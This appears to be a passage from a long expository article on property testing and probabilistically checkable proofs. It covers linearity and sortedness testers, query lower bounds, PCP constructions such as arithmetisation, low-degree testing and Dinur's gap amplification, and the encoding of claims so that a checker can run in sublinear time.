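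A pass shows only that f is close to some linear function, which need not be the intended one. A program that should multiply by 7 but multiplies by 8 passes every trial. Checking whether the self-corrected value at 1 is 7 determines whether the linear function is the intended one. This check has the same role as comparing a sorting program's output with its input.

### Why some local checks work

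A function is also linear if f(x + 1) − f(x) = f(1) for every x, but checking this equation at a few random inputs is a poor test of linearity. Let q be a million and let f(x) be the remainder when x is divided by 1,000, so that f counts from 0 to 999 and then starts again. The equation fails only where the count restarts, which is one input in 1,000, yet f differs from every linear function on about 99.9% of inputs. Comparing a few neighbouring inputs will usually miss this, just as comparing a few neighbouring entries will usually miss that the two halves of a sorted list have been swapped.

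Rubinfeld and Shapira call a description of a property robust if any object that satisfies most of its local conditions must be close to one that satisfies all of them. A tester can then check just a random selection of those conditions. The equation f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) is a robust description of linear functions, but another equation can describe the same functions exactly without being robust. Low-degree multivariate polynomials and some trigonometric functions also have robust descriptions.

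A checker can test whether a list is sorted in the same way, provided it compares the right pairs of entries. Raskhodnikova (2025), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, adds shortcuts between positions so that any two are at most two steps apart, which takes at most n log n comparisons in total. If every comparison involving either of two entries is correct, those two entries are in the right order, because a path of at most two comparisons connects them. In a list that is ε-far from sorted, at least a fraction ε/(2 log n) of the comparisons therefore fail. For a billion entries and ε = 1%, that is about one in 6,000, whereas the fraction could be as low as one in a billion if the checker compared only neighbouring entries.

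The argument also applies to other properties, such as whether a series of measurements ever changes by more than one unit per step. Some properties of images need even fewer reads. To test whether a black-and-white image consists of a black region and a white region separated by a straight line, a checker can sample a number of pixels proportional to 1/ε, regardless of the image's size, and see whether a line could separate the sampled black pixels from the white ones.

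In networks, the local evidence can be a small isolated group. Beame considers how to test whether every node can be reached from every other in a network of n nodes, each with at most d links. If connecting the whole network would require changing more than εdn links, it must contain many separate pieces, many of them small. The tester explores outwards from random nodes and rejects the network if a search runs out of new nodes before reaching a set limit. With d = 10 and ε = 1%, it explores up to 40 nodes from each of 80 starting points and misses a badly disconnected network with probability below 1/7. It would almost certainly miss a single isolated node in a network of a million.

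### Proving that a test needs many reads

Proving that no test with few reads exists requires ruling out every way of choosing which positions to read. Yao's principle, which Mittal's proof about single defects also uses, reduces this to finding a probability distribution over inputs on which every deterministic test with few reads fails. Raskhodnikova (2020), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, presents the principle as a game in which an opponent announces the distribution and an algorithm designer then chooses the test.

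The two lists that defeated the simple sortedness tests belong to a family that provides such a mixture. Each list in the family is made by cutting the ordered numbers from 1 to n, where n is a power of 2, into blocks of equal length and swapping the two halves of each block. Blocks of length 2 give 2, 1, 4, 3, …, and a single block of length n gives the list with its halves swapped. Using every power of 2 from 2 to n as the block length produces log₂ n different lists, and making any of them sorted requires changing half its entries.

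Any two positions are out of order in exactly one of these lists, the one with the smallest blocks that contain both. A set of q positions can reveal disorder in at most q − 1 of the lists, because whenever two of the positions lie in different halves of a block, so do two that are next to each other in the set. A test that never rejects a sorted list can reject only after seeing two entries out of order. If the opponent picks one of the lists at random, a fixed set of q positions therefore reveals disorder in it with probability at most (q − 1)/log₂ n. For n = 2³⁰, or slightly over a billion, a test needs at least 21 reads to succeed two times in three.

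This version assumes that the tester chooses all its positions in advance and never rejects a sorted list. Goel (2017) states in *Sublinear algorithms for graphs* that the logarithm remains even if the tester can choose positions based on earlier reads or occasionally reject a sorted list. For a fixed ε, the binary-search test is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

Adding a small requirement to a property can greatly increase the number of queries needed to test it. A linear function of n bits adds up some of the bits and outputs 1 if the total is odd and 0 otherwise. The number of queries needed to test linearity does not depend on n. Testing whether a function is linear and uses exactly k of the bits takes at least on the order of k queries, for k up to n/2.

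Raskhodnikova explains this with a proof based on communication. Alice and Bob each hold a set of k/2 numbers between 1 and n and want to know whether the sets overlap. They must exchange on the order of k bits to find out, by a known theorem. Each set defines a linear function that adds up the input bits at the positions in the set. The sum of the two functions uses exactly k bits if the sets do not overlap and at most k − 2 if they do. Two different linear functions disagree on half of all inputs, so in the second case the sum is far from every linear function that uses exactly k bits. Alice and Bob could therefore find out whether their sets overlap by running the tester on the sum. They would exchange two bits per query, one for each function's value, so the tester must make on the order of k queries.

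### Properties with rare violations

Some properties are defined by simple local conditions, yet testing them requires reading a constant share of the object. *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test* (Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova, 2005) considers strings of n bits that must satisfy a fixed list of conditions, each involving only three bits, such as the condition that bits 1, 5 and 9 contain an even number of ones. Three reads are enough to prove that a string breaks a condition, if the checker knows which three bits to read. The paper shows that for some lists, finding a broken condition takes a number of reads proportional to n, even when the string is far from satisfying the whole list.

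The proof starts with random conditions, each on the parity of a constant number of bits, and later breaks them down into conditions on three bits. The random conditions are independent, so for each one there are strings that violate it and satisfy all the others. With high probability, repairing the broken condition in such a string without breaking others requires changing a constant fraction of the bits. A checker that tests conditions at random must then find the one broken condition among a number proportional to n.

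A test can check several conditions at once by checking their sum, which a string breaks if it breaks exactly one of them. Bits that appear an even number of times in the sum cancel out, which could leave few bits to read. In the random construction, however, the sum of any large group of conditions involves a number of bits proportional to n. Ben-Sasson and colleagues also prove that no test for this kind of property can do better than checking such sums.

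The result describes how the number of reads must grow with the length of the string, n. Because the constants in the proof are tiny, the share of the string that a checker provably has to read is less than one part in 10²⁶, so the theorem rules out nothing for any string that fits on a real computer. It does rule out a general method for testing every property with three-bit conditions in √n reads, which is possible when each condition involves only two bits.

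In the linearity test, by contrast, each value of f appears in many equations, and the equations imply one another, so a function cannot break only one of them. Ben-Sasson and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that a code may need highly redundant conditions to be testable, and their proof confirms this for random codes. Ordinary documents are rarely redundant in this way. For example, if each function call in a program must match a definition elsewhere, one call can be wrong while all the others are right.

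How hard a property is to test has little to do with how hard it is to decide exactly. The three-bit conditions are hard to test, but a computer that reads the whole string can check them all in time proportional to its length. Three-colourability is hard to decide but easy to test in dense graphs. A graph is three-colourable if its vertices can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour. No known algorithm decides this quickly for large graphs, but a random sample of constant size is enough to distinguish three-colourable graphs from dense graphs that are far from three-colourable, and the tester colours only the sample. Researchers have mostly counted reads, and Ferreira Pinto, Palit and Raskhodnikova (2025), in *Computational Complexity in Property Testing*, point out that relatively little is known about how much computation testers need.

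### Constants that explode

A tester can be useless in practice even if its number of reads does not depend on n. *Polynomial Property Testing* (Gishboliner and Shapira, 2025) surveys what is known about testing graphs stored as a table with one entry for each pair of vertices. A graph with n vertices is ε-far from a property if more than εn² edges must be added or removed to obtain the property. Any property that survives the deletion of vertices, such as containing no triangles, can be tested by picking random vertices, reading all the edges among them and accepting if this small graph has the property. The number of vertices needed depends on ε and the property, but not on n.

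For triangles, the proof relies on a theorem that a graph far from triangle-free contains a fixed share of all the triangles it could have. That share may be extremely small. The best known upper bound on the sample size is a tower of exponents, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, whose height grows in proportion to log(1/ε). A tower of five 2s has 19,729 digits. The sample size actually needed may be far smaller, but it is known to grow faster than any fixed power of 1/ε. Gishboliner and Shapira describe finding an upper bound that is not a tower as a major open problem.

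Other graph properties need far fewer reads. To test whether a graph can be coloured with k colours, a sample of about k/ε vertices is enough, up to logarithmic factors. To test whether a graph is free of some fixed pattern, the sample size is bounded by a power of 1/ε if and only if the pattern is bipartite. The sample size therefore has a manageable bound for squares but not for triangles.

In the table format, sparse graphs also differ in too few entries for the tester to tell them apart. In a network of 10,000 people with ten friends each, only 0.1% of the table's entries record a friendship. Erasing them all would remove every triangle, so at ε = 1% the tester may accept the network however many triangles it contains. Beame's connectivity test avoids this problem by using a list of links for each node and measuring changes against the length of those lists.

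### Programs, contracts and prose

The obvious measure of distance for a program, the share of lines one would have to change, is a poor guide to behaviour. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in one line can make every output wrong, and renaming all the variables changes most lines without changing any outputs.

It can also make a pass meaningless, as with the non-bipartite graphs. Suppose a correct program for some task takes 5,000 lines. Any million-line program can be made correct by overwriting its first 5,000 lines with that program and turning the rest into a comment, so every million-line program is within 0.5% of a correct one. With ε = 1%, a tester for correctness could accept all of them without reading a line. A long contract has the same weakness if the parties can insert a short clause that replaces all the others.

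The alternative is to measure distance by behaviour, as the linearity test does. Each query then runs the program on one input, and a pass means the outputs are right on most inputs. Goldreich notes that the measure can weight inputs differently, so it could reflect how often each one occurs in use. But an attacker can write a program that misbehaves on only one secret input, and such a program is extremely close to correct by this measure.

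*Relative-error testing*, a recent variant, addresses part of this problem for functions that return yes on very few inputs. By the ordinary measure, all such functions are close to one that always returns no. Relative error instead compares the number of changed outputs with the number of yes-inputs. The tester also receives random yes-inputs. *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* (2025) explains that without them, the tester might need a huge number of queries to find even one. For a program with a hidden trigger, nobody can supply such samples without already knowing the trigger.

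Behavioural tests also need a way to recognise wrong outputs. A linear function has an equation that relates its outputs to each other, so the checker does not need to know any correct answer in advance. Most programs have no such equation, so a person or a trusted second program has to judge each output. A contract is harder still to test, because its behaviour is how courts and the parties would interpret it in situations that have not yet arisen.

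Consistency between clauses looks like a better candidate, since a reader can judge two clauses at a time. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses that form 500 contradictory pairs. Repairing it would require changing half the clauses, yet only about one in 1,000 random pairs is contradictory. The list 2, 1, 4, 3, … has the same pattern. A reader who samples 47 clauses and compares every pair has a two-in-three chance of finding a contradiction, but has to make 1,081 comparisons.

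Property testing suits datasets better than legal or technical prose, because a dataset that is nearly sorted, mostly free of duplicates or nearly consistent with a ranking can still be useful. In prose, a single word can determine whether a clause lets the buyer cancel. A contract that is 1% wrong may therefore be equally close to many contracts with different meanings, and nothing in the text shows which of them the parties intended. By contrast, any two different linear functions of n bits disagree on half their inputs, so a table that is less than a quarter wrong is close to only one linear function, and self-correction can recover it.

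## How can a proof be rewritten so that a few random reads expose any error?

To make a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), the producer rewrites an ordinary proof in a format with the kind of redundancy that makes linear functions easy to test. If the claim is false, anything the producer writes in that format will contain contradictions in a large share of the places a checker might look.

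### The PCP theorem

The theorem covers claims in the class NP, which are those with proofs that a computer can check quickly. This means that the length of the proof and the time to check it grow no faster than a fixed power of n, here the length of the claim. One example is the claim that some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a given list of conditions, because values that satisfy them are a proof. Another is the claim that a mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most a million characters.

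The obvious spot-check is unreliable for such claims. Sudan's review article *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* considers a checker that picks one condition at random and reads the three values it involves. If the list has a million conditions, some choice of values may satisfy all but one of them even when no choice satisfies them all. The checker then finds the error only about one time in a million.

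Arora, Lund and colleagues, in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*, proved that a different format removes this problem. In symbols,

NP = PCP(O(log n), O(1)).

The brackets give the number of coins the checker tosses, at most a constant times log n, and the number of bits of the proof it reads, at most a constant. The equation means that every problem in NP has an efficient checker V such that, for each claim x:

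- if x is true, some proof π gives Pr[V accepts x with π] = 1
- if x is false, every π gives Pr[V accepts x with π] ≤ 1/2

The number of bits read is the same however long the claim is, although the checker still reads the claim itself in full.

The limit on coin tosses keeps the proof short. A checker that tosses c·log₂ n coins has n^c possible outcomes and reads at most q bits in each, so at most q·n^c positions of the proof can affect its verdict. The checker also needs randomness. If it always read the same q bits, one could try all 2^q combinations and quickly learn whether the claim is true. Few computer scientists believe that a method this fast exists for every problem in NP.

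Arora and colleagues point out that a computer can turn an ordinary proof into a PCP in polynomial time. It can also turn any PCP that passes the check with probability at least 1/2 back into an ordinary proof, so anyone who can produce such a PCP can also produce an ordinary proof.

In *How NP Got a New Definition*, Arora imagines a mathematician who circulates a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is several thousand pages long. If the proof is rewritten, a checker who reads three random bits will catch a false proof about half the time, and reading 300 bits reduces the chance of missing it to 2^−100. The mathematician must first write the proof in a formal system such as set theory, because the conversion does not work on English.

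Running a three-bit checker 100 times reads 300 bits, and k independent runs all accept a false claim with probability at most 2^−k. But the best-known three-bit checker, by Johan Håstad, occasionally rejects a correct proof. Its designer can make this as rare as desired, and for 100 runs the probability per run should be much lower than one in 100.

### A complete PCP for three equations

Arora and colleagues use a PCP for quadratic equations that is small enough to write out in full. Its unknowns are each 0 or 1, and addition wraps around, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Take the system

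u₁u₂ + u₃ = 1

u₁u₃ + u₂ = 1

u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 0.

The claim is that some choice of values satisfies all three equations, and u = (1, 0, 1) does. If the last equation ended in 1 instead of 0, the system would have no solution. We call this version the false system.

Equations of this kind can express any claim in NP. Arora and colleagues start from a circuit that checks an ordinary proof and give each gate its own unknown. A gate that multiplies u₁ by u₂ to produce u₃ becomes the equation u₁u₂ + u₃ = 0, a gate that adds them becomes u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 0, and one more equation sets the circuit's output to "accept".

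An ordinary proof for the example consists of the three bits 1, 0, 1. The PCP replaces them with two tables:

- The linear table L has an entry for every sum of unknowns, such as u₁ + u₃. With three unknowns there are 2³ = 8 sums.
- The quadratic table Q has an entry for every sum of products uᵢuⱼ. There are nine products, counting u₁u₂ and u₂u₁ separately, so the table has 2⁹ = 512 entries. Since uᵢuᵢ = uᵢ, it also covers sums that include single unknowns.

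With n unknowns, L has 2^n entries and Q has 2^(n²). If the producer changes u₂ from 0 to 1, the four sums in L that include u₂ change. Any two different choices of u disagree in exactly half the entries of each table.

The checker first runs the linearity test from the previous section on each table, using three reads per table. A table that usually passes is close to a linear one. Every linear version of L is the correct table for some u. A linear version of Q contains the sums of some nine bits, but those bits need not be the products of the bits of any u.

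For the false system, a producer can exploit this freedom by filling L with the sums for u = (1, 0, 0) and filling Q as if u₁u₂ and u₁u₃ were both 1, even though u₂ and u₃ are 0. Both tables are linear, and all three equations appear to hold.

The consistency test detects the mismatch. The checker picks two random sums, such as u₁ + u₃ and u₁ + u₂, reads their values from L and multiplies them. The result should equal the entry in Q for the expanded product, u₁u₁ + u₁u₂ + u₃u₁ + u₃u₂. The producer's tables fail the test when the first sum includes u₁ and the second includes exactly one of u₂ and u₃, which happens a quarter of the time.

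If the tables are linear but do not match, the test fails with probability at least 1/4. Let dᵢⱼ be the entry in row i and column j of a square grid, equal to 1 if Q's bit for that product differs from uᵢuⱼ and 0 otherwise. Because the tables do not match, at least one row contains a 1. A random second sum picks an odd number of ones from that row half the time. When it does, a random first sum includes an odd number of the rows with odd counts half the time, and the test fails.

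The remaining test checks the equations. The checker tosses a coin for each equation and adds up the equations whose coins land heads. If u violates at least one equation, it violates the sum with probability exactly 1/2. This is because, whatever the other coins show, including a violated equation changes whether the sum holds, so exactly one of the two outcomes of that equation's coin gives a sum that u violates.

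In the false system, u = (1, 0, 1) breaks only the last equation. Adding all three equations gives u₁u₂ + u₁u₃ + u₁ = 1, but Q's entry for the left side is 0. The checker can also look up a sum of a million equations as a single entry.

The producer could try to hide the broken equation by altering Q. Only four random sums include that equation, so the producer can alter just those four of the 512 entries. The linearity test reads three random entries, so it would detect the change with probability at most 12/512, or 2.3%. The checker therefore uses the self-correction from the previous section, adding Q(c + r) and Q(r) for a random position r instead of reading Q(c). The altered entries then mislead the checker with probability at most 8/512, or 1.6%.

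All the tests together take 12 reads: six for linearity, four for consistency and two for the equations. They reject any proof of a false claim with probability at least 1/12. To prove this, suppose the rejection probability were lower. Then:

1. Each table would fail the linearity test with probability below 1/12, so by the bound in the previous section it would differ from a linear table in at most 1/24 of its entries.
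2. If those linear tables did not match, the consistency test would reject with probability at least 1/4, less the chance of reading a wrong entry. Its four reads make that chance at most 4/24, which leaves 1/12, a contradiction.
3. If they did match, they would come from one u, which must break some equation. The equation test would then reject with probability at least 1/2 − 2/24 = 5/12, again a contradiction.

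A correct proof passes every run. With a rejection probability of 1/12 per run for false claims, eight runs (96 reads) reduce the soundness error below 1/2, because (11/12)⁸ ≈ 0.499. Reducing it below 1% takes 53 runs (636 reads). Arora and colleagues get 1/36 instead of 1/12 because they use a weaker bound on the linearity test.

For three unknowns this is pointless, since the checker could read the three-bit solution itself. The construction is valuable because 96 reads also suffice for 20 unknowns or a million. But with 20 unknowns, L has 1,048,576 entries and Q has 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A producer could calculate entries on request instead of writing them all down, but then nothing would force it to answer from one fixed table.

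### Turning a computation into a polynomial

Polynomials provide a much shorter redundant format. The conversion of a computation into statements about polynomials is called arithmetisation.

Suppose a program starts with a number and repeatedly squares it and adds a constant c. Its trace is the list of values x₀, x₁, …, x_{N−1}, where N = 2²⁰, about a million. The arithmetic is done in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Let this field have 2⁶⁴ elements, and let α be an element whose first 2⁶⁴ − 1 powers are all different.

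Exactly one polynomial P of degree less than N takes the value x₀ at 1, x₁ at α, x₂ at α², and so on through the trace. Multiplying the input by α moves one step forward, so the program's rule becomes

P(αX) − P(X)² − c = 0 at X = 1, α, …, α^(N−2).

A polynomial is zero at all these points exactly when it is a multiple of

Z(X) = (X − 1)(X − α)…(X − α^(N−2)).

The producer therefore writes down the values of P and of a quotient polynomial W. The checker picks a random field element x and tests whether

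P(αx) − P(x)² − c = Z(x)W(x).

This takes three reads. The checker must also confirm that P has the right starting value and the claimed final value.

If even one of the trace's million steps is wrong, no polynomial W makes the two sides identical, and they differ at almost every point. This is because two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. Here P has degree at most 2²⁰, and squaring it doubles that bound to 2²¹. In a field of 2⁶⁴ elements, the two sides therefore agree at a random point with probability at most 2²¹/2⁶⁴ = 2^−43, or about one in 9 trillion.

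Real programs have memory and branches, so their rules are more complicated. Harsha and Sudan's *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity* encodes any claim in NP as a single polynomial rule of constant degree that must hold at every point of a grid. Simple linear formulas give the positions of the values the rule links, so the checker can compute where to read without a long list of addresses.

The size of the field also affects the length of the proof. A complete table of P over a field of 2⁶⁴ elements would have about 18 billion billion entries. A field of 2²⁴ elements needs only about 17 million, but a false identity may then hold at up to one point in eight.

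### Testing for low degree

The identity test is worthless unless the tables contain polynomials of low degree. Otherwise a dishonest producer can take a false P and set each entry of W to the left side of the identity divided by Z(x). Every check would then succeed wherever Z(x) is not zero. The checker therefore needs a low-degree test, which determines whether a table is close to a polynomial of limited degree.

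Checking that a table holds a polynomial in one variable takes too many reads. Any d + 1 values fit some polynomial of degree at most d, so a checker that reads a million values or fewer cannot tell arbitrary numbers from a polynomial of degree one million. Using more variables lowers the degree. The producer can arrange the 2²⁰ values of the trace in a four-dimensional grid with 32 points along each side. Some polynomial in four variables takes these values on the grid and has degree at most 31 in each variable, or 124 in total. Over a field of 1,024 elements, two different polynomials of this degree agree on at most 124/1,024, or about 12%, of the points. However, the table grows to 1,024⁴ = 2⁴⁰ entries, the square of the length of the trace.

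A degree-124 polynomial in four variables becomes a one-variable polynomial of degree at most 124 along any straight line. The producer adds a table that lists this one-variable polynomial for every line. The checker picks a random line and a random point on it, reads the line's polynomial from the new table and the point's value from the original table, and checks that they agree at that point. The test needs only these two reads, whatever the degree and the number of variables. According to Arora, it rejects with probability at least half the original table's distance from the nearest low-degree polynomial, or at least 0.1 if that is smaller. A table that differs from the nearest such polynomial in 10% of its entries therefore fails at least one time in 20.

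This guarantee requires a large enough field. The analysis by Arora and colleagues required the field's size to grow with the cube of the degree, so 1,024 elements would be far too few for degree 124. Alexander Polishchuk and Daniel Spielman later proved a version for fields whose size is proportional to the degree, which made much shorter proofs possible.

The checker must also confirm that the rule holds at every point of the grid. With one variable, dividing by Z is enough. For a grid, *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) uses one additional polynomial with twice as many variables and tests it for low degree too. This replaces the sum-check protocol, a longer procedure used in many earlier constructions.

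### Getting from long entries to single bits

The checker now makes a constant number of reads, but the entries are long. In the example, the polynomial for one line has 125 coefficients of 10 bits each, or 1,250 bits. In general, an entry's length grows as a power of log n.

Arora and Safra (1998), in *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs*, introduced a way around this called composition. Once the checker has tossed its coins, its decision depends on whether a few entries pass a short calculation. The claim that they pass is much smaller than the original claim, and the producer writes a PCP of it for every possible outcome of the coins. The checker spot-checks the PCP for the outcome it got instead of reading the entries. This works only if the entries are themselves in an error-correcting code.

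Arora and colleagues compose twice. The first round reduces the entries from a power of log n bits to a power of log log n bits. The second reduces them to single bits using the PCP for quadratic equations, whose enormous tables are manageable here because the remaining claim is tiny. The error probability of each composition is at most the sum of its parts' error probabilities. Arora and colleagues first use repetition to reduce the error of each of the three parts to 1/16, so the total error is at most 3/16.

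"Tiny" here means only that a power of log log n eventually falls below log n, as the argument requires. But for n = 2⁶⁴, log₂ n is 64, while log₂ log₂ n is 6 and its fourth power is 1,296. A table with 2^1296 entries is far too large to build, so the theorem alone does not provide a usable proof system.

Composition is also the hardest part of the algebraic proof to explain, and Amireddy and colleagues avoid it. They encode each long entry so that the checker can get any value it needs by reading a few bits. Suppose an entry is a one-variable polynomial of degree below 1,000. The power X^725 equals X^700 · X^20 · X^5. With ten variables for the hundreds, ten for the tens and ten for the units, each power of X becomes a product of three variables. The number of variables rises from one to 30, but the degree falls from as much as 999 to three, and testing for degree three takes a constant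 number of reads. A further encoding turns the field elements into bits.

The instructions for the checker and for an honest producer each fit on about one page. The researchers implemented both in Python, and another researcher verified the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

### Dinur's gap amplification

In 2007, Irit Dinur published a proof that starts from the weak spot-check and strengthens it gradually. Sudan's review describes it in terms of graph colouring. Each edge of a graph carries a condition on the colours of its two endpoints, and the claim is that some colouring satisfies every condition. The checker picks a random edge and reads the two colours. If the claim is false, every colouring breaks at least one condition, but in a graph with m edges that may be only 1/m of the conditions.

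Dinur transforms the graph in rounds. If the graph has no valid colouring, each round at least doubles the share of conditions that every colouring must break, up to a fixed limit, while the graph grows by only a constant factor. For a million edges, 20 rounds are enough to reach that limit. A graph with a valid colouring still has one after every round, so the checker still accepts correct proofs.

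A round has two steps:

- *Increasing the gap.* Each new colour records the old colours of all vertices within a few steps, so that a single new condition covers many old ones. This can raise the broken share by any chosen factor, but it takes many more colours.
- *Reducing the colours.* The number of colours returns to three, and the broken share falls by some constant factor. This loss does not depend on how many colours there were.

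The designer can therefore make the increase twice as large as the loss. If reducing the colours divided the broken share by 1,000, the other step would multiply it by 2,000.

At the end, the checker reads only two colours, each one of three possible colours, for a total of four bits, but its chance of catching a false claim may be small. The growth in each round also compounds. If each round made the graph ten times larger, 20 rounds would make it 10²⁰ times larger, which is polynomial but too large to be practical. Dinur obtained much shorter proofs by starting from an algebraic PCP by Eli Ben-Sasson and Madhu Sudan, in which the broken share is already at least one over a power of log n, so only on the order of log log n rounds are needed.

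Repeating the final check reduces the error further but adds reads. More amplification would not avoid those extra reads, because it cannot bring the soundness error below 1/2. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (2026) credits this result to Andrej Bogdanov.

### Fewer reads or shorter proofs

Researchers first reduced the number of reads. Arora and Safra began with a checker that reads on the order of log n bits, then cut this to little more than √(log n). Arora and colleagues made the number constant, and later constructions with a soundness error of 1/2 read 29 bits, then 22, 16 and 9.

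Håstad's checker reads only three bits, but an optimistic estimate in Sudan's review puts the proof length at about n^1,000,000 bits. Polishchuk and Spielman's proofs have length n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0, but checking them takes even more reads than in the original theorem. As a compromise, Harsha and Sudan designed a checker that reads 16 bits of a proof about n³ bits long, with a soundness error just above 1/2. For n = 1,000,000, that proof is still about 10¹⁸ bits long.

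| Construction | What the checker reads | Approximate proof length |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and Safra | slightly more than √(log n) bits | a fixed power of n |
| Arora and colleagues | a constant number of bits, perhaps a million | a fixed power of n |
| Polishchuk and Spielman, 1994 | a larger constant number of bits | n^(1+ε) |
| Friedl and Sudan, 1995 | 165 bits | n² |
| Håstad, 1997 | 3 bits | n^1,000,000 |
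| Harsha and Sudan | 16 bits | n³ |
| Dinur, 2007 | 2 symbols | n(log n)^C |

The last row introduces quasi-linear length, which means n multiplied by (log n)^C for some fixed exponent C. For a million-bit claim, log₂ n is about 20. The proof is then about 400 times as long as the claim if C = 2, but about 10 trillion times as long if C = 10, which is longer than in the construction by Harsha and Sudan. The theorems rarely specify C, so they do not establish which format is shorter at a realistic size.

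The number of reads matters mainly because PCPs imply that some optimisation problems are hard to approximate. Each outcome of the checker's coin flips determines a condition on the few bits it reads. If the claim is true, some proof satisfies every condition, and if it is false, every proof breaks a large share of them. An algorithm that could approximate the largest satisfiable share well enough would therefore distinguish true claims from false ones. Håstad used his three-bit checker to show that approximating such problems can be as hard as solving them exactly. For example, if each condition requires at least one of three literals to be true, random values satisfy 7/8 of the conditions on average. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a noticeably larger share, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once, unless every problem in NP has an efficient solution.

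Shorter proofs make such results stronger, because they rule out slower algorithms too. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and colleagues, 2024) constructs quasi-linear PCPs that need only two reads and have any fixed soundness error above zero, whereas Dinur's two-read version had a soundness error close to 1. So beating 7/8 takes almost exponential time, assuming that solving these lists exactly does.

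The construction by Bafna and colleagues uses high-dimensional expanders, which are sparse networks of overlapping groups. The proof assigns values to each group, and the checker compares groups that overlap. If enough comparisons succeed, the network's structure ensures that many of the local values fit one global assignment. *3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs* (2025) adapts the construction to decodable PCPs, from which a checker can also recover individual parts of the original proof.

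In the original version, the exponent C rises doubly exponentially as ε falls. Dikstein, Oppenheim and Valentiner-Branth (2026), in *Polynomial Swap Coboundary Expansion with Applications to LTCs and PCPs*, remove one of the exponentials by proving a stronger property of the network. They also report a 2026 construction of length n(log n)^C, where C does not depend on ε. It still needs only two reads, and its soundness error can shrink to one over a power of log n as the claim grows.

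The error can be even smaller, one over a power of n, if the number of reads may grow slowly. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* describes a checker that achieves this with a number of reads that is a power of log log n, and notes that nobody knows how to do it with a constant number. *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs* (2026) takes a separate approach, using ideas from the design of computers that keep working when parts fail. Its proofs have length n^(1+ε), but one random check catches a false claim only with probability one over a power of log n.

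Each of the "two reads" in these results is of a whole symbol, which can contain many bits. In the version by Dikstein and colleagues, a symbol's length in bits may grow as fast as (1/ε)^(O(log(1/ε))). If the hidden constant were 1, a soundness error of 1% would allow symbols of more than two billion bits. Checking an actual proof with hundreds of one-bit reads would mean reading far fewer bits in total.

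## Must the artifact itself be encoded?

A PCP checker reads only a few bits of the proof, but it must read the whole claim, including any program that the claim is about. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) presented the first checker that avoids this. Its running time grows only as a power of log n, so it reads a tiny part of both the claim and the proof, but it requires the claim to be encoded in an error-correcting code.

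### The 1991 checker

Babai and colleagues had in mind proofs and computations that no single person can check. Their examples were the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills an estimated 15,000 pages, and a tape that supposedly holds the output of a huge computation. Repeating the computation may not help, because a systematic error could recur. They suggested that one reliable PC could monitor "a herd of supercomputers" with unreliable software and untested hardware.

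Their theorem concerns a specification S, an input x, an output y and a witness W. The witness is whatever evidence an ordinary check needs to confirm that y is an acceptable output for x, such as a full record of the computation. Let t be an upper limit on the length of these strings and on the time the ordinary check takes. For any number k that the designer chooses:

- The producer can turn W into a new proof in time t^(1+1/k).
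- The checker runs in time (log t)^(O(k)), where O(k) means at most a constant times k.
- If W is a valid witness, the checker always accepts the new proof.
- If the checker accepts any proof with probability above 1%, the strings supplied for S, x and y are within 1% of valid encodings of exactly one specification, input and output, and a valid witness exists for those.

A larger k reduces the producer's work but increases the checker's. Suppose the ordinary check takes a trillion steps, so that log₂ t is about 40, and the hidden constant is 1. With k = 2, the checker takes about 1,600 steps, but the producer works a million times longer than the ordinary check. With k = 10, the producer works only about 16 times longer than the ordinary check, but the checker needs about 10¹⁶ steps, 10,000 times as many as the ordinary check. In 2006, Ben-Sasson and colleagues largely removed this trade-off.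 In their construction, the proof is longer than t only by a factor that is a power of log t, and the checker's running time is also a power of log t.

### Why a plain claim is not enough

A producer can attach a clean program's proof to a version with one bad line. The proof is valid, but for a different program, and a checker that makes only a few reads will almost never notice.

Encoding turns a small difference between two programs into a large one. Suppose a code makes the encodings of any two different programs differ in more than 20% of their positions. The proof contains its own encoding of the program it is about, and the checker compares randomly chosen positions in that encoding with the same positions in the encoded program it received. If the two programs differ in even one line, 21 comparisons reveal the mismatch more than 99% of the time.

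The producer might also supply a string that is not a valid encoding. In this code, no string is within 10% of two valid encodings, so everyone who decodes a string that close to a valid encoding gets the same program. A producer who corrupts 5% of the encoded program therefore doesn't change the program that people decode. Babai and colleagues call such a claim "imperfect" and let the checker either accept or reject it. The specification must be encoded too, since a producer could otherwise prove that the output meets a slightly weaker requirement.

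Short claims do not need to be encoded, because the checker can read them in full. Babai and colleagues argue that short claims are rare. Computations tend to have long inputs and outputs, and even a mathematical theorem becomes long once it includes all the definitions and axioms it relies on.

### Who does the encoding?

If the checker encodes the artifact, it has to read all of it once. Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld raise this objection to relying on coded inputs in *Fast approximate PCPs*. With a coded input, the checker's running time no longer depends on the input's length, but producing the code takes time too. The checker therefore loses its advantage if it makes only one check. It can still gain if it checks many claims about the same artifact, because it only has to encode the artifact once. Encoding also requires no understanding, so a computer can encode a million-line program in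 far less time than a person needs to review it.

If the producer does the encoding, the checker can still run in sublinear time, but the check covers only the encoded string. A dishonest producer could supply an encoding of a clean program along with an ordinary text file of a bad one. The proof would pass, and the user would run the text file. To benefit from the check, the user must run the program decoded from the string that was checked. Similarly, the parties to a contract would have to sign a copy printed from the decoded string.

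Decoding the whole artifact means reading all of it, although a computer that runs a program has to load it anyway. A user who needs only one record of a large dataset can decode that record alone. The code in the 1991 paper lets a user recover any single bit in time that is a power of log N, where N is the length of the original message, even if up to 10% of the encoded string is wrong.

### What the proof does not settle

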